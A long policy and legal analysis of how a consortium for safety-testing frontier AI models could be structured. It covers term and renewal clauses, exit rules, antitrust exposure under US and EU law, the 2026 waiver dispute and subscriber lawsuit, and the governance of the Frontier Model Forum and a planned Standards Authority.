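Supporters of fixed terms also argue that they are easier to sign, but a member's financial commitment depends on how soon it can stop paying. A company that pays $2 million a year commits itself to $6 million under a three-year fixed term, but only $500,000 under an open-ended agreement with three months' notice. SEMATECH's two-year notice period meant that its largest members were always committed to about $30 million. A lawyer worried about cost should therefore look at the notice clause as well as the end date. A fixed term may still be easier to sign because it ends without any member having to withdraw, and because competition authorities may view it more favorably.

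### Arguments for continuing

Setting up and winding down a testing team takes up a larger share of a short term than a long one. Suppose a consortium needs four months to hire testers, secure its computers and arrange access to models, and loses another two months at the end as staff look for new jobs. A one-year term then leaves six of 12 months for full testing, or 50%, while a three-year term leaves 30 of 36 months, or 83%.

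A continuing body can borrow staff from its members without depending on them entirely. SEMATECH had about 400 technical staff, of whom some 220 were on loan from member companies for between 6 and 30 months. If the average loan lasted 18 months, about 12 people returned to their companies each month with what they had learned. Executives said this was one of the easiest ways to spread the consortium's technology. The other 180 or so stayed and knew how the consortium worked, and a testing body would need a similar core of long-term staff.

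A laboratory that holds unreleased models and test questions about biological weapons needs locked rooms, isolated networks and vetted people, and its secure systems are expensive to build. If the consortium closes, it has to destroy or move everything safely, and a successor has to pay for new systems and persuade each developer to trust them. A continuing body avoids this and keeps its old transcripts and test settings.

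Economic theory gives another reason to bind members for some time. Flamm and Wang review models in which rival companies fund research through a joint venture. If each company chooses its own contribution, the models predict less useful research than with no venture, because each company relies on the others to pay. They predict the largest amount of useful research when the companies jointly commit to a level of funding. The models assume that every company in the industry joins, which is unlikely in AI. Still, they suggest that a partnership will probably be underfunded if its members can stop paying at any moment. Either a term of several years or a long notice period for ending dues would commit members to paying.

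### Writing the renewal clause

A renewal vote is useful only if members have something to judge. Flamm and Wang report that SEMATECH's members had never consistently tracked what they gained from it, so researchers who later tried to estimate the benefits had to rely on companies' guesses. A testing consortium should decide what it will count before the first test. Members could ask:

- For what share of the time did each member's newest model have complete results?
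- How many serious flaws did the shared tests find that the developer's own tests had missed?
- How many of those flaws led to a fix, a delayed release or a better in-house test?
- What share of deliberately planted flaws did the testers find?

The last question helps members judge whether a year without serious findings is good news. Members should also set a target for each count and ask someone outside the consortium to check the figures. A good target leaves little room for argument. For example, one of two AI projects that NIST and the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, began in 2026 aims to increase drone production capacity tenfold within two years. Any consortium could claim to have met a vaguer aim such as "improve collaboration on safety".

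The size of the majority needed for renewal also affects cooperation during the term. Suppose each of five members independently has an 80% chance of voting to renew. The chance of renewal is then 33% if the vote must be unanimous and 74% if four votes are enough. The 33% chance is below the 46% that the two-developer model required with six rounds and noisy results, so giving every member a veto could weaken cooperation long before anyone used it. It is safer to let a large majority renew and let the others leave.

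Members would ideally vote on renewal after the last release of the term, but testers want to know months ahead whether they will have jobs. In a two-year term, members could vote six months before the end, based on everything that has happened since the previous vote. If a member seriously broke the rules after the vote, the others could reopen the decision.

### Leaving and closing

A member that has given notice knows which round is its last. With six months' notice and releases every four weeks, it would have six or seven more rounds in which to learn from its rivals while holding back its own best work. Long notice still gives the remaining members time to replace the lost funding or cut the budget. If one of five equal members leaves a consortium that costs $10 million a year, the others' shares rise from $2 million to $2.5 million each.

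The agreement can treat a departing member's payments and access differently. The member could keep paying for, say, six months, and the common tester could go on testing its models during that time, but the member would stop receiving new test questions and confidential findings on the day it gave notice. If members test each other's models directly, access to unreleased models would end that same day for both sides.

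Some duties have to continue after a member leaves, and the agreement must say who keeps what. SEMATECH's early rules gave members exclusive use of its knowledge for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a small fee. They also barred equipment makers that SEMATECH had helped from selling the resulting equipment to non-members for a year. SEMATECH later dropped both rules, after strong criticism of the sales ban. Exclusive use is even harder to defend for safety tests, because a dangerous model from a non-member can harm everyone. But publishing the tests can spoil them or help attackers, so releasing everything when the partnership ends would be a mistake.

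One set of rules might look like this:

| Material | When a member leaves | When the consortium closes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts, model copies and other access | The tester and the leaver each return or destroy what they hold, and an outsider checks | The tester returns or destroys everything within weeks |
| Tests that the members paid for together | The leaver may keep using retired questions, but gets no new ones | A successor named in advance receives them; safe questions become public, and dangerous ones stay in a secure archive |
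| Tests that one member contributed | The owner takes them back, but the tester may use them until the next full revision | The owner takes them back, and the other members may keep using them on their own models |
| Transcripts and scores | The tester keeps them for two years in case of disputes | A neutral archive keeps them for two years and then destroys the confidential parts |
| Flaws that developers have not fixed | The leaver keeps them secret until the developer fixes them, up to an agreed limit | Every member stays under the same duty, and someone outside keeps track of the fixes |

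Members should settle these points at the start, when nobody knows who will leave first. Under SEMATECH's final report, the consortium would keep using the assets it had bought with pooled federal and member money until it dissolved. A testing consortium also needs to name who receives its assets when it dissolves, and to set aside enough money to shut down safely.

### Signs that a consortium has outlived its use

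The clearest sign that a consortium is no longer useful is a whole term in which no member fixes a flaw, delays a release or improves a test because of the shared work. By then it is probably providing little more than reassurance. Another warning sign is that nearly every model passes the tests, especially if no one is writing harder ones.

Members may also stop contributing before they formally leave, for example by sending junior staff, handing over models late or not sharing their newest tests. A review should look for this, because companies may prefer to keep paying dues rather than be seen leaving a safety body. Several departures for the same reason should also prompt a review, but they don't necessarily mean the body will fail. SEMATECH, for example, grew after some of its members left.

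If a regulator begins to run the same tests with better access, or if accredited evaluators can run them for any developer, the partnership's members may be paying for the same work twice. They could then close the shared testing team and give its tests to the regulator or evaluators, or keep only the work that nobody else does, such as exchanging warnings about new kinds of attack.

### When each option fits

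| Option | Conditions that favour it | Main thing to guard against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single project | The members have never worked together; the models are already public; the task has a clear finish, such as comparing two sets of tests | Nobody keeps the tests or checks whether developers fixed the flaws |
| Fixed term | Members need a firm limit on cost or legal exposure; a law or a new public body will soon take over the work | Members hold back near the end, and staff leave early |
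| Renewable term | Members expect to continue but do not yet fully trust each other; they can agree on what to count | Vetoes or late votes that make renewal look unlikely |
| Open-ended membership with notice | Members know each other well; failures are rare, so records have to cover many years; the risks will not go away soon | Drift in the body's purpose, and leavers who go on learning from rivals |
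| Standing body that runs time-limited projects | Models change often; testers need secure systems and long experience; the dangers worth testing for keep changing | Staff who extend projects to protect their jobs, unless the body's own mandate also comes up for renewal |

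## Choosing a legal form that competition law allows

Whatever term the founders choose, their agreement is one between competitors, and competition law exists largely to police such agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade in some way, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints.

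Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without weighing any justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output normally fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which means weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. The Supreme Court described the usual steps in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021):

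1. The challenger shows that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices or slowing the improvement of products.
2. The members show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The challenger shows that the members could have had the same benefit from a less restrictive agreement.

A shared library of safety tests would probably pass the first step, because it doesn't lead any member to sell less or charge more. An agreement to test every model for at least six weeks could fail at the third step, because members can share tests without setting each other's release schedules.

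Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than a consortium's founders may expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the rule of reason does not allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful. A consortium can therefore argue that shared testing makes its members' products better. It will have much more trouble arguing that developers need to restrain their rivalry because it makes them careless, which is the usual argument for an agreed pace of development.

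The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can all sue, and private parties bring most of the cases. A private plaintiff who wins is entitled to three times its loss and can collect the full tripled amount from any one of the conspirators.

### Which activities carry the most risk

Felstead thinks that most safety cooperation between AI developers would survive a legal challenge, and that red-teaming each other's models and sharing incident reports are among the activities least likely to cause trouble. He thinks the larger problem is that developers who are unsure of this may decide that cooperation isn't worth the cost of an investigation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly treats technical warnings about attacks and weak points as safer, and release timing, training investment and the pace of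 development as closer to the legal limit. The third row of this table is inferred from both sources.

| What the members do | Likely treatment in a US court | How to lower the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share test methods, questions and scoring rules | Rule of reason, low risk | Let non-members use the tests on fair terms |
| Exchange results and warnings | Rule of reason, with more risk if the results reveal release dates or unreleased abilities | Send full results only to the tester and the model's developer, and technical warnings to everyone |
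| Adopt a common threshold for release | Moderate risk if the threshold is advice, high risk if members bind themselves to it | The tester reports the score and each member decides alone |
| Agree to delay or pause | Possibly illegal per se | Leave timing to each member, or to legislators |

Shared testing can unintentionally reveal when members plan to release their models. If the rules give a common tester two weeks with each model before release, anyone who learns that a model arrived on 1 March can guess that it will go on sale around the 15th. The tester's calendar is therefore commercially sensitive, and its staff should not share it with the members. Developers who test each other's unreleased models directly have no intermediary to withhold this information, which is a legal reason, in addition to the commercial ones, for using a common tester.

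Competition law prohibits some agreements even when their purpose is safety. Felstead's example is a promise by two laboratories not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can afford to keep testing. A court would probably treat this as price fixing. Members may divide up the writing of tests, with one taking biology and another hacking, but they may not divide up customers.

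Pauses are the hardest case. Felstead works through four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett (2023), in which developers stop work on a model, and on similar models, when tests find a dangerous ability:

- If each developer pauses on its own, perhaps under public pressure, there is little risk, because nobody has agreed to anything.
- If developers sign a contract to pause when a third party's tests find a danger, the risk is considerable, because on its face the contract restricts output.
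- If each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause whenever the auditor reports a failure by any of them, the arrangement still works like a joint restriction. Objective tests and an independent auditor would give the developers an argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, developers who obey it do not break antitrust law.

The third version looks most like a common tester with a release rule attached. Separate contracts do little to help, because a single failure would still stop every company that signed. The joint pause in the 2023 consortium proposal has the same weakness unless a government orders it.

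A restriction is easier to defend when the testing could not work without it. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia argued in comments to the federal agencies that an ancillary restraint must be subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary to its purpose, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. A ban on distilling a rival's model during a test would probably qualify, because no developer would hand over a model without it. So would a duty to deliver a model to the tester two weeks before launch, if the test takes two weeks. A rule that no developer launches until all have passed would not, because the tester can do its work without it.

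### The US law on research ventures

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after companies complained that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology, and widened it in 1993.

The Act defines a joint venture broadly, covering experiments and systematic study, the development or testing of basic engineering techniques, and the collection and exchange of research information. It also covers turning findings into practical applications, including "the experimental production and testing of models, prototypes, equipment". Felstead relies on this phrase to argue that jointly designed red-teaming protocols and shared benchmarks would probably qualify. The conclusion is sound, but the word "models" is weak support for it. The statute dates from the 1980s and lists models with prototypes and equipment,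 so the word probably meant trial versions of a machine. Founders would be safer describing an evaluation as "systematic study".

The first protection is automatic and requires a court to judge the venture under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. But it covers people "making or performing a contract", so members need a signed agreement even for a short exercise like the one OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2025.

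To get the second protection, the members must tell the DOJ and the FTC within 90 days of signing who belongs to the venture and what it is for. The government then publishes a notice, and the members file again when anyone joins or leaves. Anyone who later wins a case over the notified activity can recover only their actual loss, not three times that amount. If a court found that a testing agreement had cost customers $100 million, the members would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. Members who win a case may recover their legal costs, mainly when the claim was frivolous or brought in bad faith.

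The definition leaves out the activities that worry antitrust lawyers most. These are exchanges of cost, price, sales or marketing information that the venture does not reasonably need, agreements that restrict how a member markets or provides its own products, and agreements to divide markets. Common release thresholds and agreed delays therefore fall outside the Act. That alone does not make them illegal, but members lose the guarantee of the rule of reason and the limit on damages.

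Standards bodies can also notify the government and get similar treatment while they develop voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures. This protection covers the body but not the companies that take part in it. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI qualified, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face ordinary antitrust law for what they agreed there.

Felstead would amend the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. That would fill the main gap, but Congress would have to define the safety grounds for a pause narrowly enough that companies could not use them to protect an old product from a better one.

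### The European exemption

European law offers more definite numbers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for those whose benefits reach consumers, that restrict no more than they need to, and that leave real competition in place. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether they meet that standard. The European Commission spares many research partners the exercise through a block exemption, Regulation 2023/1066, which runs until 30 June 2035. These are its main conditions:

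- Members who compete with each other may hold no more than 25% of the relevant market between them when they sign.
- The exemption lasts as long as the joint research. If the members also exploit the results together, it continues for seven years after the first sale in the EU, and after that for as long as their combined share stays at or below 25%.
- Every member must have full access to the final results.
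- A clause that limits output or sales, or fixes prices, generally takes the entire agreement outside the exemption, including the harmless parts.

According to the regulation's preamble, which Felstead quotes, cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. Developers who test together because they have different blind spots fit that description well. The market-share limit is much harder for them to meet, since three members with 10% of the market each would already exceed it, and a consortium of the leading developers almost certainly would. The members could make the reasonable but new argument that the relevant market is for testing tools, which few of them sell, because their joint research produces tests rather than models.

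A consortium that hides its test questions from members would also have difficulty giving them full access to results. The members could treat the testing method as the shared result and each batch of questions as material the tester uses up, but their lawyers would have to defend that distinction.

An agreement that misses the exemption can still be legal, but its members must be ready to prove its benefits themselves. They should not count on a generous reading, because in September 2026 Europe's top antitrust enforcer argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

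### Where American guidance stood in December 2026

From 2000 to 2024, US companies could consult the antitrust agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. These set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One covered partners with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered research partners who faced at least three other independent research efforts that could substitute for theirs. Among five developers of equal size, two could collaborate within the research zone because three rivals would remain, but a group of three would fall outside it. The old zones would therefore have given little protection to a consortium of leading developers, as Felstead recognises.

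The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into replacements, and comments closed in May, according to AI Central's newsletter *The “Safety” Cartel*. One group asked for a 25% threshold for research partners, while the state attorneys general opposed exceptions for particular industries. The agencies were still working on the update on 1 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the update should cover. On 17 November the Chamber was still asking, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether AI safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance. There was no public sign of replacement guidelines by early December.

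Founders can instead ask the government about their own plan. Under its business review procedure, the DOJ answers that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reported in August that the department had revived the procedure. The following month Stanley Woodward, who was running its Antitrust Division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". The department was also reportedly considering guidance on AI safety.

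No frontier developer has announced a letter on joint testing. Felstead suspected in 2025 that developers feared the middle answer, which would leave them no wiser and might draw attention to them. A letter covers only plans that the companies have not yet carried out, and the department publishes the request with its reply. The letter states only the department's present intention, which can change, and it does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The division's leadership was already changing, as President Trump had nominated Adam Candeub to head it in July, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

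A letter is still worth having for a narrow plan. Courts may give the agencies' view some weight in private lawsuits, and describing the plan to the government helps developers check whether it contains more than testing.

### The dispute over a waiver

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow the development of the most advanced AI together. He thought the government should mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. To do so, he thought, it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Three days later OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company saw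 no need for a waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He cited airlines as competitors that help each other on safety.

Current and former enforcers mostly opposed a waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading developers wanted protection from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, made a similar charge. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under the previous administration, said that genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request a ruse.

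Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different activities. OpenAI's position is persuasive for shared tests and technical warnings, which the rule of reason and the 1993 Act already accommodate. It doesn't help with an agreed slowdown, where Amodei was right to see a legal problem. The word "narrow" is also open to question, because Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

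A waiver from the executive branch would give companies only limited protection, because private plaintiffs could still sue. Agencies can promise not to sue, but only Congress can create a statutory exemption that stops private suits. In cybersecurity, the agencies stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns, and Congress added an exemption in 2015. Felstead favours a similar law for AI, and describes a draft by the Law Reform Institute that would exempt exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk". "Assistance" is a broad word, and a company might try to stretch it to cover a pause.

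A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff is closer to the cybersecurity model. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In September a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the bill had been added to the annual defence bill, though Bloomberg said any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing by the end of the year.

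A legal duty to test would help a consortium more than a waiver from competition law would. According to Infocom, a Greek trade publication, OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law that would make laboratories submit new models to independent evaluators. If the law set the tests and the minimum testing time, competitors would not need to agree on them.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

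On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (called xAI in other reports) in a federal court in northern California, seeking to represent paid subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026) describes the claims in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*. The plaintiffs date the alleged agreement to slow AI development mainly to 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs say that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They accept that any company may slow down by itself but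 object to what they call the "shortcut" of doing so collectively.

On these facts, the evidence of an agreement looks thin. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behavior by companies is not enough without facts that suggest an actual agreement. The plaintiffs have more than similar behavior, since the executives publicly endorsed the same proposal on the same day. But the endorsements concerned a general aim, and the reports describe no agreed speed, date or penalty.

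The plaintiffs would also have to show a loss. The release dates given earlier show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had 22 between January and 12 September, or about 0.6 a week. They had 11 in the next nine and a half weeks, or more than one a week. These counts are a crude measure, because a slowdown agreed in September would affect models still in training. Still, subscribers would struggle to show that they had received less by mid-November.

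The suit affects how a testing consortium should behave, although it is not about testing. A plaintiff who needs to prove that the defendants agreed on a speed would look first in the records of any body where they met. If members discuss test results and launch plans at the same meeting, the minutes could contain the detail that this complaint seems to lack.

### The White House accord and its regular meetings

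Eleven days after the suit, OpenAI's president and the heads of the other three defendants signed the voluntary White House accord, along with Meta and Nvidia. Each company accepted four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord sets up no common auditor or single test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

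The clause gives rivals a respectable reason to meet, but no immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and encouraged their programme of buying up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court said that such approval would not have protected them, because Congress had set out a formal procedure that they had not followed. Felstead points to a similar procedure today in Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and gives companies that carry them out a defence against antitrust claims, but a one-page pledge falls far short of such an agreement.

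Companies that attend these meetings should therefore take the same precautions as trade associations. They need a written agenda and a competition lawyer in the room, and they should send safety staff rather than sales or product managers. Nobody should mention launch dates. The meetings can suitably produce a standard for how to run a hacking test, but a shared understanding about when to release models that fail the test would raise all the problems of an agreed pause.

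### Comparing the legal forms

The choice of legal form does not settle the antitrust question. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the NFL's 32 teams argued that the company they had set up to license their logos was a single business, which could not conspire with itself. The Supreme Court held that the teams remained separate competitors even when they acted through the company. A consortium's form has more effect on who pays when something goes wrong, how quickly work can start and how easily it can stop. The times in the table are rough estimates.

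| Form | Liability | Speed | Ease of ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract between members | Each member answers for its own breaches; no separate body absorbs claims by outsiders | Weeks to a few months | Easy: it ends on a date or by notice, and there is little to divide up |
| Non-profit membership body | The body answers for its own debts and can buy insurance; members are usually shielded | Several months to write by-laws, appoint a board and hire | One member can leave easily; closing means settling debts and passing on assets |
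| Joint venture company | Owners usually risk only what they put in | Slowest, with shares to value and possible merger review | Hard: someone has to buy a leaver's shares, or the owners wind up the company |
| Research agreement with a government agency | The agency's standard terms usually leave each side with its own risks | Quick to join if it already exists, slow to negotiate from nothing | Easy to leave, but the agency can also end or change it |

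These shields cover ordinary debts and accidents. If a test escapes from its isolated network and damages a stranger's computers, the victim would normally claim against the tester and its insurer if the tester is a non-profit. If the members work together under a simple contract, the victim would claim against whichever members ran the test. No legal form protects a member from liability for its own antitrust violation.

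Two developers that want to test each other's models once need only a contract. If members want permanent testers, secure systems and a place to keep unreleased models, a non-profit body fits better, because its staff can keep each member's secrets from the others. A joint venture company mainly suits owners who want to share profits, and a testing body should not have profits to share. A joint venture might also attract more scrutiny, because the state attorneys general want collaborations that resemble mergers to go through merger review.

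NIST's AI consortium uses the government form, a cooperative research and development agreement. The agency can contribute staff, equipment and laboratories but no money to its partners, and it can keep the results of joint work from public disclosure for up to five years. This form would suit tests that draw on government knowledge of weapons. The drawback is that the consortium depends on its host, and NIST changed its consortium's purpose.

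A consortium in the United States could combine a non-profit body with standard testing contracts, and do the paperwork in this order:

1. The founders write down exactly what they will share, and leave every decision about price, release and training to each member.
2. They ask the DOJ for a business review letter before any joint testing starts.
3. They sign the founding agreement and testing contracts, and notify the DOJ and the FTC within 90 days.
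4. If members operate in the EU, their lawyers record which market they used for the 25% test and why the benefits justify the agreement if it fails.
5. They file a new notice whenever a member joins or leaves.

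## Membership, voting and independence

Developers who set up a non-profit testing body are its owners, its customers and the companies it tests. Its by-laws therefore have to stop members from using their votes or fees to get an easier test. The Frontier Model Forum has worked under a simple constitution since 2023. The founders of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI want it to be more like a regulator.

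### How the Frontier Model Forum works

The Forum is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for trade associations. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, executive director Chris Meserole leads it under an operating board of member representatives, and it does not lobby. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed the White House accord but was not among them.

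The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) sets out three entry criteria. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* gives more detail on each:

- A member must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale.
- It must have a record of safety. In 2024 this meant publishing its guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, supporting outside evaluations, and having a review process that could delay or suspend a release.
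- It must intend to contribute. In 2024 this included supporting the Forum financially for at least three years.

For membership purposes, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. A developer eight months behind the leaders could therefore qualify, but one fourteen months behind probably could not. The Forum chose this definition to include more companies that could contribute than a strict "state of the art" rule would.

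The annual report lists six directors, one from each member company and none from outside. Four have titles in policy or global affairs, and none has a title in model testing. That makes sense for a body that mostly publishes guidance, holds workshops and runs a voluntary information-sharing agreement, but it would be a poor board for a laboratory that has to tell a member its model is dangerous.

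The Forum's published rules do not give it the power to inspect a member's model, order a test, delay a release or impose a fine. Each member must have a review process that could stop a release, but the member runs that process and decides the outcome. The most the Forum could plausibly do to a careless member is end its membership.

### The planned Standards Authority

The Information reported in September that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch the Standards Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December there was no public confirmation that it had started. The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July called for a US organisation to test the most powerful systems before release, according to The Straits Times. He proposed modelling it on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves.

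The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. 李 reported that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Stan wrote only that the draft had too little support inside the administration. The companies are now building the industry side of what was meant to be a public-private system.

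According to 李, the planned authority would:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not agreed whether the authority should also run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some in the group thought it lacked the resources and wanted more tests in addition to its own. Nobody had settled how the authority and the center would divide the work. If both test the same model, their results can differ, and the developer will advertise the more favorable one. A rule that the more worrying result stands until someone explains the difference would help.

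The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and other posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were also on the list. The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's Center. The group had not yet approached some of these people, so the list is better evidence of the kind of leader the founders want than of who will lead.

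Both scientific candidates know the subject very well, but both would have conflicts of interest. Barnes would advise a body that certifies auditors while running an organisation that might want certification. Christiano would advise on standards for a company whose parent foundation he helps to govern. The field is so small that a rule against all such ties would exclude almost everyone qualified. It is more realistic to publish the ties and keep each adviser out of decisions those ties affect.

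### What FINRA has that an unsupervised body would lack

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that took its present form in 2007. Its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which in practice requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, supervises it.

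| Question | FINRA | The Standards Authority, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must companies join? | Yes, if they trade securities for the public | No law requires it, and the membership rules are undecided |
| Who checks its rules? | The SEC, which publishes proposed changes for comment and can overturn them | Nobody outside the industry |
| How does it get evidence? | Firms and their staff must hand over records and answer questions, or risk losing the right to work in the industry | Members hand over what they have agreed to |
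| What can it do to an offender? | Fine, suspend or expel a firm, and bar individuals | The founders have not set this out |
| Who hears appeals? | An internal council, then the SEC, then a federal court | The founders have not set this out |

FINRA's by-laws also require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from within it, and small, mid-sized and large firms each elect their own governors. The 1934 Act requires fair representation of members and forbids rules that burden competition without good reason. If a group of large brokers wrote a rule to hurt small ones, the SEC could reject it.

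Supervision also makes harsh penalties lawful. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business at once, and the court doubted that a private body could do that without government review. The Standards Authority would not have this problem, because a developer it expelled could keep selling its models.

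The founders can recreate a few of these powers by contract. Members could promise to hand over records, accept an outside arbitrator and leave a deposit from which the body could deduct fines. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and only until their notice period ends.

### Who may join

Entry rules usually fail by admitting only companies that resemble the founders. Requiring "a proven record at the frontier", for example, excludes every company that has not yet reached the frontier. Early signs of this problem are that nobody new has joined after two or three years, or that the criteria changed soon after an unwelcome company applied. The opposite mistake is to admit anyone who pays, which makes membership little more than a badge. A sign of this is that the body has never refused or questioned an applicant.

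The Forum's second criterion creates a different problem for a testing body: if only developers with a good safety record can join, the developers whose models most need testing stay outside. Founders can avoid this by testing the models of any developer that accepts the access terms and pays for its tests. The developer would gain a vote after, say, two tested releases and proof that it had fixed the problems the tester found.

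In September, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that nobody disputes the need for guardrails, only "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Even a rule written in good faith can favour large companies because testing has a fixed cost. If a mandatory test cost $3 million per release, that would be 0.01% of annual sales for a developer with sales of $30 billion and 3% for one with sales of $100 million.

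Developers of open-weight models also worry that competitors could write rules that exclude them. A company that has published its model's files can't withdraw the model. If three companies that mostly sell access through their own servers require every developer to be able to withdraw a faulty model, they ban a rival way of doing business, even though the rule sounds sensible.

OpenAI has said that it wants to work towards common standards with other frontier laboratories. The membership rules have not been settled. 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The plan as reported would therefore exempt smaller developers from the tests at first. Hassabis argues that the body needs substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire good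 people and pay for large-scale testing.

Safety is also a reason to treat open models differently. Meserole told Congress that when someone distils a stronger model and releases the result openly, criminals get the abilities without the safeguards. A developer can patch a model on its own servers but can't recall a file it has published, so a stricter test before publication is reasonable.

These replies answer the charge only in part. A developer that escapes the first tests but has no vote may later have to obey rules it had no part in writing. The need for industry money is a reason for large companies to pay, but they can do so without controlling the votes. There is no public evidence that the three intend to shut anyone out, but the reported structure would let them. Cohere can ignore the standard while it is a voluntary label, but having no vote will hurt the company if governments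 or large customers start to demand that label.

Founders can check whether each rule addresses a danger or restricts a way of doing business. "No release if the model gives detailed help with a biological weapon after ordinary attempts to remove its safeguards" addresses a danger and applies to everyone, while "The developer must control all access" restricts how developers offer their products. Founders could also forbid rules that burden competition unnecessarily, as FINRA's statute does, and have an outside arbitrator hear complaints from non-members.

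### Who sits on the board and how votes count

A board of member employees will tend to protect the members, because even conscientious directors are paid by companies whose launches are at stake. Boards then add a few outsiders. When this fails, it is usually because the seats stay empty or go to former employees and current investors of the members. A founder should ask for a majority of outside directors from the start, because members will rarely vote later to give up control. The early sign of trouble is that the outside directors get their board papers after the members have agreed.

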